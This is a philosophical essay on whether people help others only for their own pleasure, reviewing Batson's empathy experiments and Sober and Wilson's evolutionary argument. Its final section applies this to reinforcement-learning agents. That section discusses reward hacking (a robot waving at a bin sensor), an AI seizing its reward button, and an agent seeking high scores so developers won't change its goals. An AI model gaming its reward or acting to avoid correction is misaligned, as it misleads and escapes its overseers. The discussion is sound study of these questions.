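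Hedonists who dismiss a person's report of caring about a neighbour for her own sake also lose some support for their own view. Mill, for one, relied partly on self-observation. But if introspection can't detect such concern, Mill couldn't use it to rule out such concern in himself. Observing others is more promising, because an experimenter can offer people a way to feel better without helping and see whether they take it.

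## Experiments on whether people help others for their own relief

Peter may have cleared the gutters out of concern for his neighbour or to avoid guilt. We could find out which by removing the guilt and seeing whether he still cleared them. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues spent about four decades running laboratory tests of this kind. Participants learn that someone needs help. The researchers vary how easily participants can get some benefit for themselves without helping, and then compare how many help. Participants don't have to report their own motives. But each experiment tests only the benefit that the researchers chose to vary, so critics of hedonism have to test the possible benefits one at a time.

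### Empathy and the selfish explanations of it

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern for someone produces an ultimate desire for their welfare. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defines empathic concern as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need", such as sympathy. Batson contrasts it with personal distress, which includes feelings like alarm and anxiety. Under his hypothesis, people can also help for other reasons, and a stronger desire may outweigh their concern.

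In 1987, Nancy Eisenberg and Paul Miller pooled the results of many studies and found that people who feel more empathy tend to help more. Egoists can accept this, since empathy might make helping more useful to the helper. Some suggest that empathy is unpleasant and that helping ends it. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville gave this explanation for why we would save an innocent baby from harm. Others suggest that people fear blame or guilt if they don't help, or look forward to praise, pride or a better mood if they do. These fears and hopes can explain why empathy increases helping only if people expect more blame, guilt or pleasure when they feel empathy.

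### Taking Elaine's place

In 1981 Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues tested the idea that people help others to end their own distress. They had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working for the researchers, and the students were watching a recording presented as closed-circuit television. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and an assistant suggested that the participant might take her place.

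The researchers told half of the participants that they could go home if they refused, and the other half that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the participants, her answers closely resembled their own, and for the rest they were very different. People tend to feel more empathy for those they think are like them.

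| Condition | If people want only relief | If empathy creates an ultimate desire to help | Took Elaine's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, free to leave | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low empathy, must keep watching | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High empathy, free to leave | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High empathy, must keep watching | Many help | Many help | 82% |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only for the women who felt high empathy and were free to leave. If they had wanted only relief, they could have got it more easily by going home, but ten of the eleven chose to take the shocks. Leaving was a real temptation, since far fewer of the low-empathy women helped when they could go.

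With eleven women in each condition, the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. The experiment therefore can't rule out that being free to leave affected the high-empathy group, though the effect was probably smaller than it was on the others.

The questionnaires may also have changed more than empathy. A reader of the blog post *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone* wondered whether participants who were told that Elaine's values differed from their own found those values so repellent that they were content to see her punished. That might explain why only 18 per cent of them helped her, but hedonists still have to explain why the women who liked Elaine stayed to help her.

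In 1982 Miho Toi and Batson told students about Carol, who had been in a car accident and needed help catching up on a course. They raised or lowered empathy by asking students either to imagine how Carol felt or to listen objectively. They varied ease of escape by saying that Carol would either return to the students' class or study at home. The pattern of helping was the same as with Elaine.

A 1983 experiment by Batson and colleagues had a different result. When they told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this compatible with Batson's hypothesis, because a desire to help can be ultimate and still be weaker than the desire to avoid pain. That is right, but hedonists would expect the same result, so it doesn't favour either side.

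### Expecting to be haunted

The escape experiments assume that people who leave expect to stop feeling bad. This assumption is one of the weak points in Batson's work, which Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, judged to have made "illuminating progress" without resolving the debate. Few people would expect to stop worrying about their suffering mother just by leaving the room. Women who felt little for Elaine may have expected to forget her once they left, while women who felt a lot may have expected to stay upset about her, in which case helping was the only way to get relief.

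Researchers can test this explanation because it makes a claim about what participants expected. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues manipulated whether participants thought they would go on remembering the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed the memory would be fairly easy to escape. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a book chapter on these rival explanations, reports that two experiments by Stocks favoured the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

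Stocks's experiment was similar to offering participants the drug that would have erased Lincoln's memory of the piglets, though the test works only if they believed what the researchers told them about their memories. The encyclopedia's current entry, which Stich and Doris co-wrote, concludes that the empathy-altruism hypothesis explains people's behaviour in situations like these better than the desire for relief does.

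### Blame, guilt and God

To test whether people help because they fear blame, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The students then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some thought Janet and the experimenter would both know if they refused. Others returned their answers in sealed envelopes and thought nobody would find out.

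adambrown.info's *Moral psychology*, a set of reading notes, gives the average scores for the time students offered. When others would know, the scores were 0.67 with low empathy and 1.71 with high empathy. When nobody would know, they were 1.29 and 2.44. So empathy raised the score by about 1.0 in public and 1.2 in secret, whereas fear of blame should have made its effect much larger in public. Students also offered more time in secret whatever their level of empathy, which is odd if they were trying to look good.

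People can still feel guilty about refusing to help when a sealed envelope keeps their choice secret. In 1988 Batson and colleagues therefore gave some participants an excuse, for instance by showing them that most of the people asked before them had said no. The excuse made participants with little empathy help much less, but those with more empathy helped nearly as often with an excuse as without one. If the participants with more empathy had been helping only to avoid guilt, the excuse should have made them help less too. A hedonist can reply that the excuse wasn't good enough, because someone who feels sorry for a victim will still feel guilty even if other people refused. This is plausible, but the hedonist would have to say what excuse would be good enough.

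The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests an egoistic explanation that keeping the help secret can't rule out. Many people believe that God sees what they do and may punish them for it. If they also expect worse punishment for neglecting someone they pity, they might help Janet in secret only to protect themselves. Religion seems to produce some self-interested helping. Batson and colleagues reported in 1989 that, among Christian participants, two common ways of being religious were associated with more helping, but for egoistic reasons. Helping associated with a third way of being religious was consistent with altruism.

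Fear of God can't explain why unbelievers help others. A hedonist who relies on it should therefore predict that empathy makes little difference to how much unbelievers help, and researchers could test this by comparing them with believers.

### Cheering oneself up

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help because helping cheers them up. This would explain why high-empathy participants didn't leave, since leaving would not have improved their mood as much as helping.

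In one experiment, Cialdini's team gave some high-empathy participants money or praise before they had the chance to help. These participants helped no more than people with low empathy. In another, the team gave participants a placebo and said it was a drug that would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would think helping could not make them feel better. Participants who believed this helped less, even though they felt a lot of empathy.

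The results with money and praise are the best evidence for hedonism in this literature, because people helped less once they had less to gain emotionally. But the money or praise may have distracted participants from the victim. To avoid this distraction, Batson and colleagues in 1989 told some participants that they would soon have a mood-lifting experience, such as watching a pleasant film, whether or not they helped. High-empathy participants still helped at a high rate.

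John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) told participants about a young woman with two problems and got them to feel empathy for her over one of the problems. Empathy made participants more likely to help with that problem but not with the other. Participants who only wanted to cheer themselves up should have been willing to help with either.

Perhaps people were looking forward to a more specific pleasure, such as that of being the one who helped. Batson's team tested this in 1988 by giving participants a chance to spare someone electric shocks and then, in some cases, telling them that the person had been let off for another reason. High-empathy participants were in a better mood if the person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped. This counts against a desire for the pleasure of having helped, but it is compatible with a desire for the pleasure of good news.

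In 1991 Batson and colleagues tested whether people help in order to enjoy hearing good news about the person they helped. They told some participants that they would hear how the person got on, and told others that they would not. High-empathy participants were no less willing to help when they expected to hear nothing, so the prospect of good news does not seem to have motivated them. But they may have assumed that things would turn out well and enjoyed the thought, as someone can take comfort in life insurance without ever seeing it pay out.

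### Feeling at one with the other person

Ten years later, Cialdini gave a different explanation. In three studies published in 1997, he and his colleagues asked participants how much they would help people with whom they had closer or more distant relationships. Participants also picked the pair of overlapping circles that best represented their relationship with the person, and rated how readily they would call the two of them "we". The researchers combined these answers into a measure of "oneness". Once they controlled for oneness, empathy no longer improved predictions of how much people would help. They suggested that people help others because they see themselves in those they help, in which case the helping would not be selfless.

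Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that the studies had several methodological problems. They ran two experiments designed to avoid these, and found that empathy did affect helping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a more basic objection. If Sophia saves at thirty for her old age, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at seventy. People can feel close to someone, or think she is very like them, without believing that they are her, and picking a pair of overlapping circles doesn't show that they believe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if participants were merely vague about where they ended and the other person began, their behaviour should have been vague in the same way, and it wasn't. The women who took Elaine's place knew which of them would get the shocks.

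Even if Cialdini were right, this would not support hedonism much. If a woman wants her sister to recover because she regards her sister's welfare as part of her own, her motive might be a form of egoism. But she wants her sister's recovery, not a pleasant experience of her own.

### Larger samples and other kinds of experiment

Most of these experiments had few participants, and psychologists have since failed to replicate many findings from small studies. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 680 people online, and registered their plans in advance. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. But egoists already accepted that link, and the evidence against them comes from the results about escape, excuses and mood.

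In 2020, McAuliffe and colleagues also pooled earlier experiments to measure how the standard instructions affect empathic concern. Telling participants to stay objective reduced it, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably raise it above the level of people given no instructions. So the "high empathy" groups were probably feeling roughly what people ordinarily feel on hearing such a story. That makes the results more relevant to everyday life, where people hear about others' troubles without being told to stay objective.

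Behavioural economists study generosity by having people divide money with strangers under set rules. Their results are less relevant to this question than they may seem. In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson agreed that empathy probably plays little part in most of these experiments. Because the rules are so open, participants are likely to worry about social norms and how they look to others. Economists may call a choice altruistic because it costs the person money, even if she made it to avoid feeling mean.

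### What a hedonist can still say

In 2011 Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the evidence, and that the empathy-altruism hypothesis was therefore probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he had not ruled out all the alternatives. Some participants may ultimately have wanted to act on a moral principle or follow a norm of their culture. Others may have helped out of habit, without any ultimate desire.

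These are good objections to the claim that people are altruists, but the first two do not support hedonism, since a desire to do one's duty is not a desire for pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, helping from habit would refute egoism, but an act that doesn't come from an ultimate desire is evidence neither for nor against hedonism as defined here. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) themselves argued for a pluralism of motives for helping, which allows for plenty of self-interest.

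A better reply for the hedonist is that people have several selfish reasons for helping at once. A participant who can end her distress by leaving may still help to avoid guilt, and one who has an excuse not to help may still do so to cheer herself up. Removing one benefit at a time might therefore reduce helping only slightly, and experiments with a dozen people in each group would probably miss the difference. To test this, researchers could offer several hundred people an easy exit, secrecy, a good excuse and the prospect of forgetting, all at the same time.

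Even then, the hedonist could appeal to an inner reward that the experimenter had not removed. Sober and Wilson point out that experimenters can fairly easily show that people aren't helping for money or reputation, by arranging for them to get neither. Feelings are harder to control. Sober and Wilson don't consider a person who helps for the sake of a warm feeling an altruist. As Brunero reports, they imagine a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping people, and they don't think his helping makes him an altruist.

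The most likely remaining reward is relief from the distress of deciding to abandon someone, which hedonists also use to explain Maria's choice. None of these designs removes that distress, because every participant has to decide. The hedonist then has to say that the women who took Elaine's place expected a few moments of it to feel worse than a series of electric shocks. That isn't absurd, since the shocks were supposed to be mild, and fewer people volunteered when they expected real pain. Researchers could test this by asking participants beforehand how bad they expect the shocks and the distress to feel.

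## The evolutionary argument against hedonism

Sober and Wilson doubted that experiments on helping could rule out every inner reward, so in their 1998 book *Unto Others* they turned to evolutionary evidence. Even if two motives lead to much the same behaviour, one may have been more likely to evolve. They argued that natural selection probably gave human parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, which would make hedonism false.

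### Altruism in biology and altruism as a motive

In the evolutionary sense used by biologists, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the organism's own inclusive fitness and raises that of another organism (Stich, 2006, *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*). Inclusive fitness is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that will exist in later generations. This definition does not involve motives, so even a plant could be altruistic. A mother who nurses her son because she ultimately wants him to be well is a psychological altruist, but her nursing is not evolutionary altruism, because the survival of a son who carries her genes raises her inclusive fitness.

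Some biologists doubt that evolutionary altruism exists. Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Even if every helpful act in nature benefits the helper's genes, it does not follow that every helper wants to benefit herself.

It is also a mistake to infer what a desire is for from why it evolved. People may want water only because wanting it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but what they want is water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites William James's comparison with a steamship, which burns coal throughout an ocean crossing although that is not the purpose of the voyage. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called this mistake the "biologist's fallacy". Richard Dawkins came close to making it when he wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that "we are born selfish", and in a later edition he asked readers to ignore such sentences.

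The fact that parental love spreads genes doesn't show whether parents secretly seek something for themselves, because selection could have favored any motive that got children fed.

### The argument from parental care

Sober and Wilson chose parental care because hardly anyone doubts that selection favoured it. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured human parents who looked after their children.
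2. Parents look after their children because of what they want and believe.
3. Selection could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them ultimate desires only for their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain, together with feelings and beliefs that make caring seem the best way to satisfy these.
4. Both designs were about equally available to our ancestors and used about the same amount of energy.
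5. Parents with an ultimate desire for their children's welfare would look after them more reliably.
6. Other things being equal, selection favours the more reliable design.
7. So human parents probably have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare.

The conclusion allows parents to want pleasure too, and Sober and Wilson thought that they probably do.

The fourth premise concerns the availability and energy use of the two designs. A design is available if the genetic variation needed to produce it existed in the ancestral population, since selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Sober and Wilson thought both designs were available because both use beliefs and desires, which our ancestors already had. They thought the designs would use similar amounts of energy because they differ only in what the desires are about. As Garson points out, it is hard to see why representing "you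 eat ice cream" should use more calories than representing "I eat ice cream".

Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise, on reliability.

### One link or three

Grace hears her baby, Sam, crying at three in the morning and believes that he needs her. If she ultimately wants Sam to be well, she only has to work out how to help him and want to do so more than she wants to stay in bed.

Stich describes two ways a hedonistic parent, Grace, might come to help Sam. In the first, she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. In the second, which Sober and Wilson had in mind, she feels bad now because Sam needs her, and she believes that helping him will end the feeling. The second also requires her to know that she feels bad, and why.

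Both kinds of parent have to notice that Sam needs something and work out what, so we can leave those steps aside. The altruistic parent then needs one more link: her desire for Sam's welfare has to prevail over her other desires. The hedonistic parent needs three more. Her belief that Sam is in trouble has to cause distress, the distress has to outweigh the comfort of staying in bed, and she has to believe that helping Sam is the way to end it.

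Suppose, for illustration, that each link works 95 per cent of the time and that the links fail independently. The altruistic parent then gets up 95 per cent of the time, and the hedonistic parent 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. The table shows the results for more reliable links.

| How often each link holds | Care with one link | Care with three links | Failures in 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
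| 95% | 95% | 85.7% | 50 against 143 |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 10 against 30 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1 against 3 |

The hedonistic parent fails about three times as often in every row, but the gap shrinks from 93 nights in a thousand to two. Sober and Wilson therefore need to show more than that the hedonist's chain is longer. How much the extra length matters depends on how reliable selection could make each link, and nobody has measured that.

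### Tracking the child or tracking a feeling

The arithmetic reflects a general principle that an organism which needs to respond to something usually does better to track that thing than to track something correlated with it. For example, a gardener who needs to know whether her tomatoes are dry can feel the soil or look at the rain gauge. If the gauge agrees with the state of the soil nine days in ten, and she reads either one correctly 95 per cent of the time, she will be right on 95 days in 100 if she goes by the soil, but on only about 86 if she goes by the gauge.

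The principle holds only if the correlation is imperfect, since otherwise the gauge would do just as well. Checking the soil must also not take much more effort than checking the gauge, and she must read the soil about as accurately as she reads the gauge. If she judged the soil correctly only 80 per cent of the time, she should trust the gauge.

In Grace's case, the child's welfare corresponds to the soil and her own feelings to the gauge. Sober and Wilson thought it very unlikely that a parent's distress would match her beliefs about her child perfectly. The condition about accuracy also seems to hold, because on their account Grace's distress is a response to her belief that Sam is in trouble. If that belief is wrong, her distress will be misplaced too, so relying on it can't correct the mistake.

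That may not be true of every feeling. A baby's cry could upset a parent before she has any opinion about what is wrong, and that distress might get her out of bed sooner than a considered belief would. Selection could therefore favor parents who find crying unpleasant, but it doesn't follow that ending the unpleasantness is all they want.

### Whether feelings are too unreliable

Stich accepts that the link between belief and feeling will sometimes fail, but he doesn't think this would keep it from evolving. Fear, anger and disgust also depend on such links. Animals evolved fear even though they could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believe they are in danger.

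He says the same about the strength of the feeling. Sober and Wilson pointed out that the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a head massage, which would take "tricky engineering". Fear needs equally careful adjustment, since the sight of a tiger has to frighten you much more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run. The philosopher Edouard Machery added that the altruistic parent has the same problem, because she has other ultimate desires and selection has to make her concern for her child strong enough to outweigh them.

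These are good replies, and they weaken the case for counting three links against one. But fear is an awkward example for a hedonist to rely on. A hiker who meets a bull wants to get out of the field. A pill that calmed her while she stayed there would not give her what she wants, so her fear moves her even though getting rid of it is not her aim. If parental distress works like this, it makes Grace want to help Sam without any reasoning about how to feel better. Her desire to help would then be ultimate, because it did not come from another desire combined with a belief.

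Sober and Wilson also argued that two routes to parental care are more reliable than one, so selection should have favoured parents with both altruistic and hedonistic motives. If the altruistic route works 95 per cent of the time and the hedonistic route 86 per cent, and they fail independently, at least one will work about 99 per cent of the time. Stich objects that backups have disadvantages. People have only one heart, although a second would sometimes save their lives, and Sober and Wilson did not show that the benefits of a second route to parental care would outweigh its disadvantages.

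Another difficulty is that a parent could have two hedonistic routes, one based on her present distress and the other on the guilt she expects to feel later. The value of a backup is a reason to expect more than one route, but not to expect that one of them will be altruistic.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot dislodge

Stich takes Sober and Wilson's remaining argument more seriously. A hedonistic parent cares for her child only as long as she believes that this will make her feel better, and evidence can change that belief. Suppose Grace's baby, Sam, has colic. She gets up night after night, nothing she does helps, and she feels worse than if she had stayed in bed. If she wants only to feel better, she has some reason to stop, whereas an altruistic parent would have a reason to try something else.

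Stich points out that failure need not make the hedonist give up, because she may decide that she chose the wrong remedy and go on believing that *helping* Sam would relieve her. He thinks this belief is still vulnerable, since misleading evidence or a theory, sensible or not, could undermine it. If she lost it, she would look after Sam only by accident. An ultimate desire for Sam's welfare doesn't depend on any such belief.

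Stich nevertheless thinks the argument fails, because not everything that functions like a belief can be revised like one. He calls the exceptions "sub-doxastic states". They play a role in something like reasoning, but other beliefs have little effect on them and people usually can't find them by introspection. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, the rules of grammar that people follow when they speak are like this. A person may be thoroughly mistaken about these rules and go on speaking as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke hold that young children have innate assumptions about physical objects, and that these continue to influence people who have since learned better theories.

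Perhaps the thought "If I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is also fixed in this way. If so, no number of bad nights would make Grace give it up. Her desire to help would be as secure as an altruist's, although she would still want Sam to be well only for the sake of her own feelings. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out that parents are like this.

One could respond that such a parent isn't a hedonist, because instrumental desires depend on beliefs. If a fixed state isn't a belief, her desire for Sam's welfare is ultimate. But this would settle the matter by definition. Grace would still want Sam to be well only because something in her represents his welfare as a way to feel better, and Stich seems right to call that desire instrumental.

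It is less clear that the fixed state would make her as reliable as an altruist. Grace also has ordinary beliefs, and these may include the belief that earplugs or a large glass of wine would dull her distress. If she ultimately wants only to feel better, she has a reason to try them. The fixed state would have to override every such belief, including beliefs about remedies that didn't exist when it evolved. In Carey and Spelke's account, people keep their innate assumptions alongside the theories that contradict them, so a fixed state need not silence other beliefs. The altruistic parent has no such temptation, since wine does nothing for Sam. (A hedonist who expects to feel guilty however much she drinks would be harder to tempt.)

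Garson's reply to Stich is more general. Stich's parent needs an ultimate desire for her own pleasure, a fixed state connecting that pleasure with her child, and an instrumental desire for the child's welfare, whereas the altruist needs only an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. Stich's design can therefore fail in more ways. For instance, a mutation might prevent the fixed state from developing. Garson concludes that Stich has reduced the difference in reliability but not eliminated it.

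### How much a small difference matters

If the remaining difference is tiny, selection might not act on it. Garson answers that very small differences in fitness can have large effects over long periods. If one parent in a hundred has the altruistic design and it gives a reproductive advantage of one part in a thousand, the ratio of altruists to hedonists grows by 0.1 per cent each generation. After about 9,200 generations, 99 parents in a hundred will have the design. At 25 years to a generation, that takes 230,000 years, and parental care is much older than that.

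With an advantage of one part in a hundred thousand, the same change would take about 23 million years. In a population of a few thousand, chance would usually affect which genes spread more than so small an advantage would. A difference in care also need not lead to a difference in surviving children, since Sam will almost certainly be fine if Grace stays in bed one night. So Garson's point is correct, but it helps Sober and Wilson only if the difference in reliability is large enough, and neither he nor they can say how large it is.

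A better design also has to arise before selection can favour it. Garson credits Stich with observing that the argument doesn't guarantee that altruism would have evolved, even if it was the better solution. Our ancestors could presumably already feel pain and want to avoid it, so making them feel bad about their children's troubles may have been a smaller step than giving them a new ultimate desire. On the other hand, a creature can want its young to be safe without having beliefs about its own feelings, and the hedonist's design needs such beliefs. It is hard to say which consideration matters more, so Sober and Wilson's claim that the designs were equally available is closer to an admission that we don't know than to a finding.

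Garson thinks the argument is still strong but defeasible evidence, to be combined with evidence from neuroscience and social psychology. He cites Armin Schulz's *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), which reassessed the argument in light of Stich's criticisms. Lemos judged the argument too weak to support its conclusion, and Stich denies that it is evidence for altruism at all.

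"Strong" seems too generous, since nobody knows how reliable any of the links are. But Stich's denial goes too far. He shows that a hedonistic parent *could* be reliable if selection had fixed the right thought in her mind, but an altruistic parent doesn't need that to have happened. This makes altruistic parents somewhat more probable. Even this modest conclusion assumes that the two kinds of parent sometimes behave differently, which is the assumption that Harman's dilemma exploits.

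### From parents to strangers

Sober and Wilson thought that similar reasoning applied beyond parents, to other members of a group.

Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, doubts that evolution alone would explain concern for people outside the family. He grants for the sake of argument that Batson's experiments show that some people are altruists, but points out that all of the participants were American and nearly all were college students, a group whose psychology is often unusual. Altruism might therefore be common in some cultures and rare in others.

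Stich describes how someone could acquire an ultimate desire to help strangers. In his example, Emma obeys her community's moral norms as a child because she believes that God will punish her if she doesn't. She later loses that belief but still wants to obey some of the norms for their own sake. The philosopher Chandra Sripada has suggested that selection gave people a mechanism for acquiring such desires, because groups coordinate better when their members follow the same norms. If the local norms require people to help strangers, Emma will acquire an ultimate desire to help them. Selection would explain why she acquires norms at all, while the content of those norms would depend on her community's history. Stich allows that selection may have built in parental concern directly.

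Emma's case also complicates Sober and Wilson's argument. They assumed that an instrumental desire tends to disappear once the person stops believing that it serves her other ends. Stich remarks that this will often be false unless the mind keeps track of why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when that reason no longer holds. So a parent who first cared for her child to feel better might go on caring after she stopped expecting to feel better. Her care would then be more reliable than Sober and Wilson supposed, but she would no longer be a hedonist.

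### Why reinforcement hedonism survives

Reinforcement hedonists can accept Sober and Wilson's view that parents have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Grace may want her son Sam to be well for his own sake, and the pleasure of seeing him smile may keep that desire alive.

Garson explains why the argument can't be adapted to work against reinforcement hedonism. On the adapted argument, Grace's care still depends on how she feels if her desire would fade without pleasure, so a desire that needed no pleasure to sustain it would be more reliable. Sober and Wilson could say that their two designs use about the same amount of energy, because the designs share the same machinery and differ only in what the desires are about. But reinforcement hedonism and its rivals disagree about what machinery keeps desires going in the brain. Nobody knows what the alternative machinery would be,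 so nobody can say whether it would use more energy than pleasure does or whether our ancestors could have evolved it.

Greater persistence might not be an advantage. The rats in Dickinson's experiment stopped seeking sugar water once it had made them feel sick. An animal whose desires never responded to pain or pleasure would keep pursuing things that harmed it. Natural selection might therefore have let feelings strengthen and weaken most desires, but made a parent's desire for her child's welfare unusually hard to weaken.

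## Which view of motivation arguments about reward-seeking AI assume

Garson holds that pleasure strengthens desires without being what they are for. Engineers can say something similar about reward in reinforcement learning. A developer writes a program that scores an agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm uses the score, called the reward, to change the agent. Suppose that a cleaning robot that sees a wrapper on the floor puts it in the bin 20 per cent of the time and drives past it otherwise. Adjustable numbers in its neural network, called weights, set these odds. When the robot happens to bin a wrapper, the program gives a reward of 1, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that binning becomes more likely in similar situations. In the simplest "policy-gradient" methods, it changes each weight by

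step size × reward × how steeply the log-probability of the robot's action rises with that weight

If the robot's only weight were the log-odds of binning and the step size were 0.5, a single reward would raise the probability of binning from 20 to about 27 per cent. A reward of 0 would leave it unchanged.

The robot need not receive the reward as information, and nothing in the formula settles what the robot is trying to do. So people disagree about whether such agents will come to seek reward, and they often argue from what human beings are like. (An agent can "want" something in the relevant sense without feeling anything, as long as the goal guides its choices.)

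### Two senses of "reward maximiser"

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The AI researcher Alex Turner quotes this line to criticise it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning theory defines an ideal agent as one that maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually counting later rewards for less, as de Font-Reaulx (2026) explains in *Evidentialism about Reward*. But this definition only ranks policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by how much reward they collect.

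Two robots could clean the same floor for different reasons. The first wants a clean floor. The second wants reward and believes that binning wrappers will get it. Both bin every wrapper they see, so they collect the same reward and, in the textbook sense, maximise it equally well. Then both learn that waving an arm in front of the bin's sensor also earns reward. The second robot starts waving, while the first keeps picking up wrappers.

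Once waving is possible, the policy with the highest score includes waving, but training may not produce a robot that waves. Some algorithms are certain to find the best policy, but only if the agent tries everything often enough. Turner says that if human learning met this condition, the reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would raise your estimate of the value of each step toward it until you went to get it. Most people never try cocaine, so nothing reinforces making the journey.

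Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. The choice is much like Maria's between happy postcards and a living son. But choosing reward would not show that the agent is a terminal reward-seeker, one that pursues reward or a grader's approval as an end in itself. The agent might want a high score because a low one would lead its developers to change its other goals.

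### From pleasure-seeking people to reward-seeking agents

The simplest argument from human motivation to AI goes like this.

1. A reward signal in the brain shapes what people do.
2. People ultimately pursue that signal.
3. Training with reward shapes AI agents in much the same way.
4. So AI agents will ultimately pursue their reward signal.

The second premise combines psychological hedonism with the claim that pleasure is the brain's reward signal. Without psychological hedonism, the comparison with people suggests only that AI agents will want reward among other things. Without the claim about pleasure, even someone who pursues only pleasure is not pursuing their reward signal, and the comparison suggests that AI agents will pursue something that usually accompanies reward.

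The second claim is doubtful even if hedonism is true. A common model of learning in the brain is temporal-difference learning, in which an animal keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate by its error:

error = (reward received + value of the new situation) − value of the old situation

In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1, and the sound's value rises from 0 to 1. Next time the mouse expects the cheese, so the error is (1 + 0) − 1 = 0, and it learns nothing. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine activity encodes this error. If pleasure were the same signal, fully expected cheese would give no pleasure, and nobody would enjoy a breakfast that was exactly as good as they expected. Pleasure could instead correspond to the reward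 term in the equation, but then researchers would have to find that term in the brain. Berridge's evidence that wanting and liking depend on different systems makes a simple match less likely. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the error signal and doesn't think they are the same.

Pluralists can accept a weaker version of the argument, which doesn't need hedonism. People sometimes pursue rewarding experiences even when this does great harm to everything else they care about, so AI agents might too. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner's follow-up to his 2022 essay, suggests that many people would try stimulating their own reward circuits ("wireheading") if they could do it reliably, and points to drug addiction. Another commenter mentions obesity, since manufacturers have learned to make food that people find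 extremely rewarding.

The first commenter also suggests that most people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way of getting reward. This is the hedonist's explanation again, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that Peter cleared the gutters to avoid guilt. We would have to ask whether people would take a drug that gave them enormous pleasure without harming their health, if it also made them stop caring about their children. If most would refuse, they are not just being careful about how they get reward. (A defender could still say that the thought of abandoning the children is too painful, as Sober and Wilson's reply has it.)

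### Turner's pizza

Turner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the human case. His argument is roughly this.

1. Reward shapes what people want, through something like reinforcement learning.
2. Most people nevertheless mainly want things other than reward.
3. Training with reward shapes AI agents in a similar way.
4. So training with reward need not produce an agent that mainly wants reward.

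Turner imagines that you go for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. These may include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, or that you should take a bite if the slice is near your mouth. Next time you are more likely to think and act this way. Since none of these thoughts was about reward, the pizza didn't strengthen a desire for reward. If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have grown stronger, and you would have become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. But you would also have been thinking about the shop and the slice, and those thoughts would have grown stronger too.

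Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. If the AI learns that a person presses a button to give the reward, it could seize the button. Turner argues that it would have no motive to do so, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not thoughts about obtaining reward. To make this easier to see, he suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't sound like something anyone would want.

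The pizza example supports Turner's conclusion less clearly than the trash example. The first thought on his list is that it will be *fun* to hang out with your friends. A hedonist would say that this expectation of pleasure is what motivates you, and that the other thoughts are only about how to get it. If the evening then strengthens the thought about fun, you become more inclined to do what you expect to enjoy. Turner must also assume that you want your friends' company for its own sake, which the example doesn't show.

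He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects capable AI agents to have weaker, secondary goals that concern reward. In a footnote, he asks whether a person about to eat pizza would choose the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. He concludes that people are usually weakly motivated by their own experiences.

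So Turner is a pluralist about motives, and pizza is one of the easier cases for a hedonist. If the footnote is right, most people want pizza mainly as a means to pleasure. But the same people might choose Luca's long life over the happy postcards. Arguing only from pizza would overstate how much people resemble reward optimizers, and arguing only from parents would understate it.

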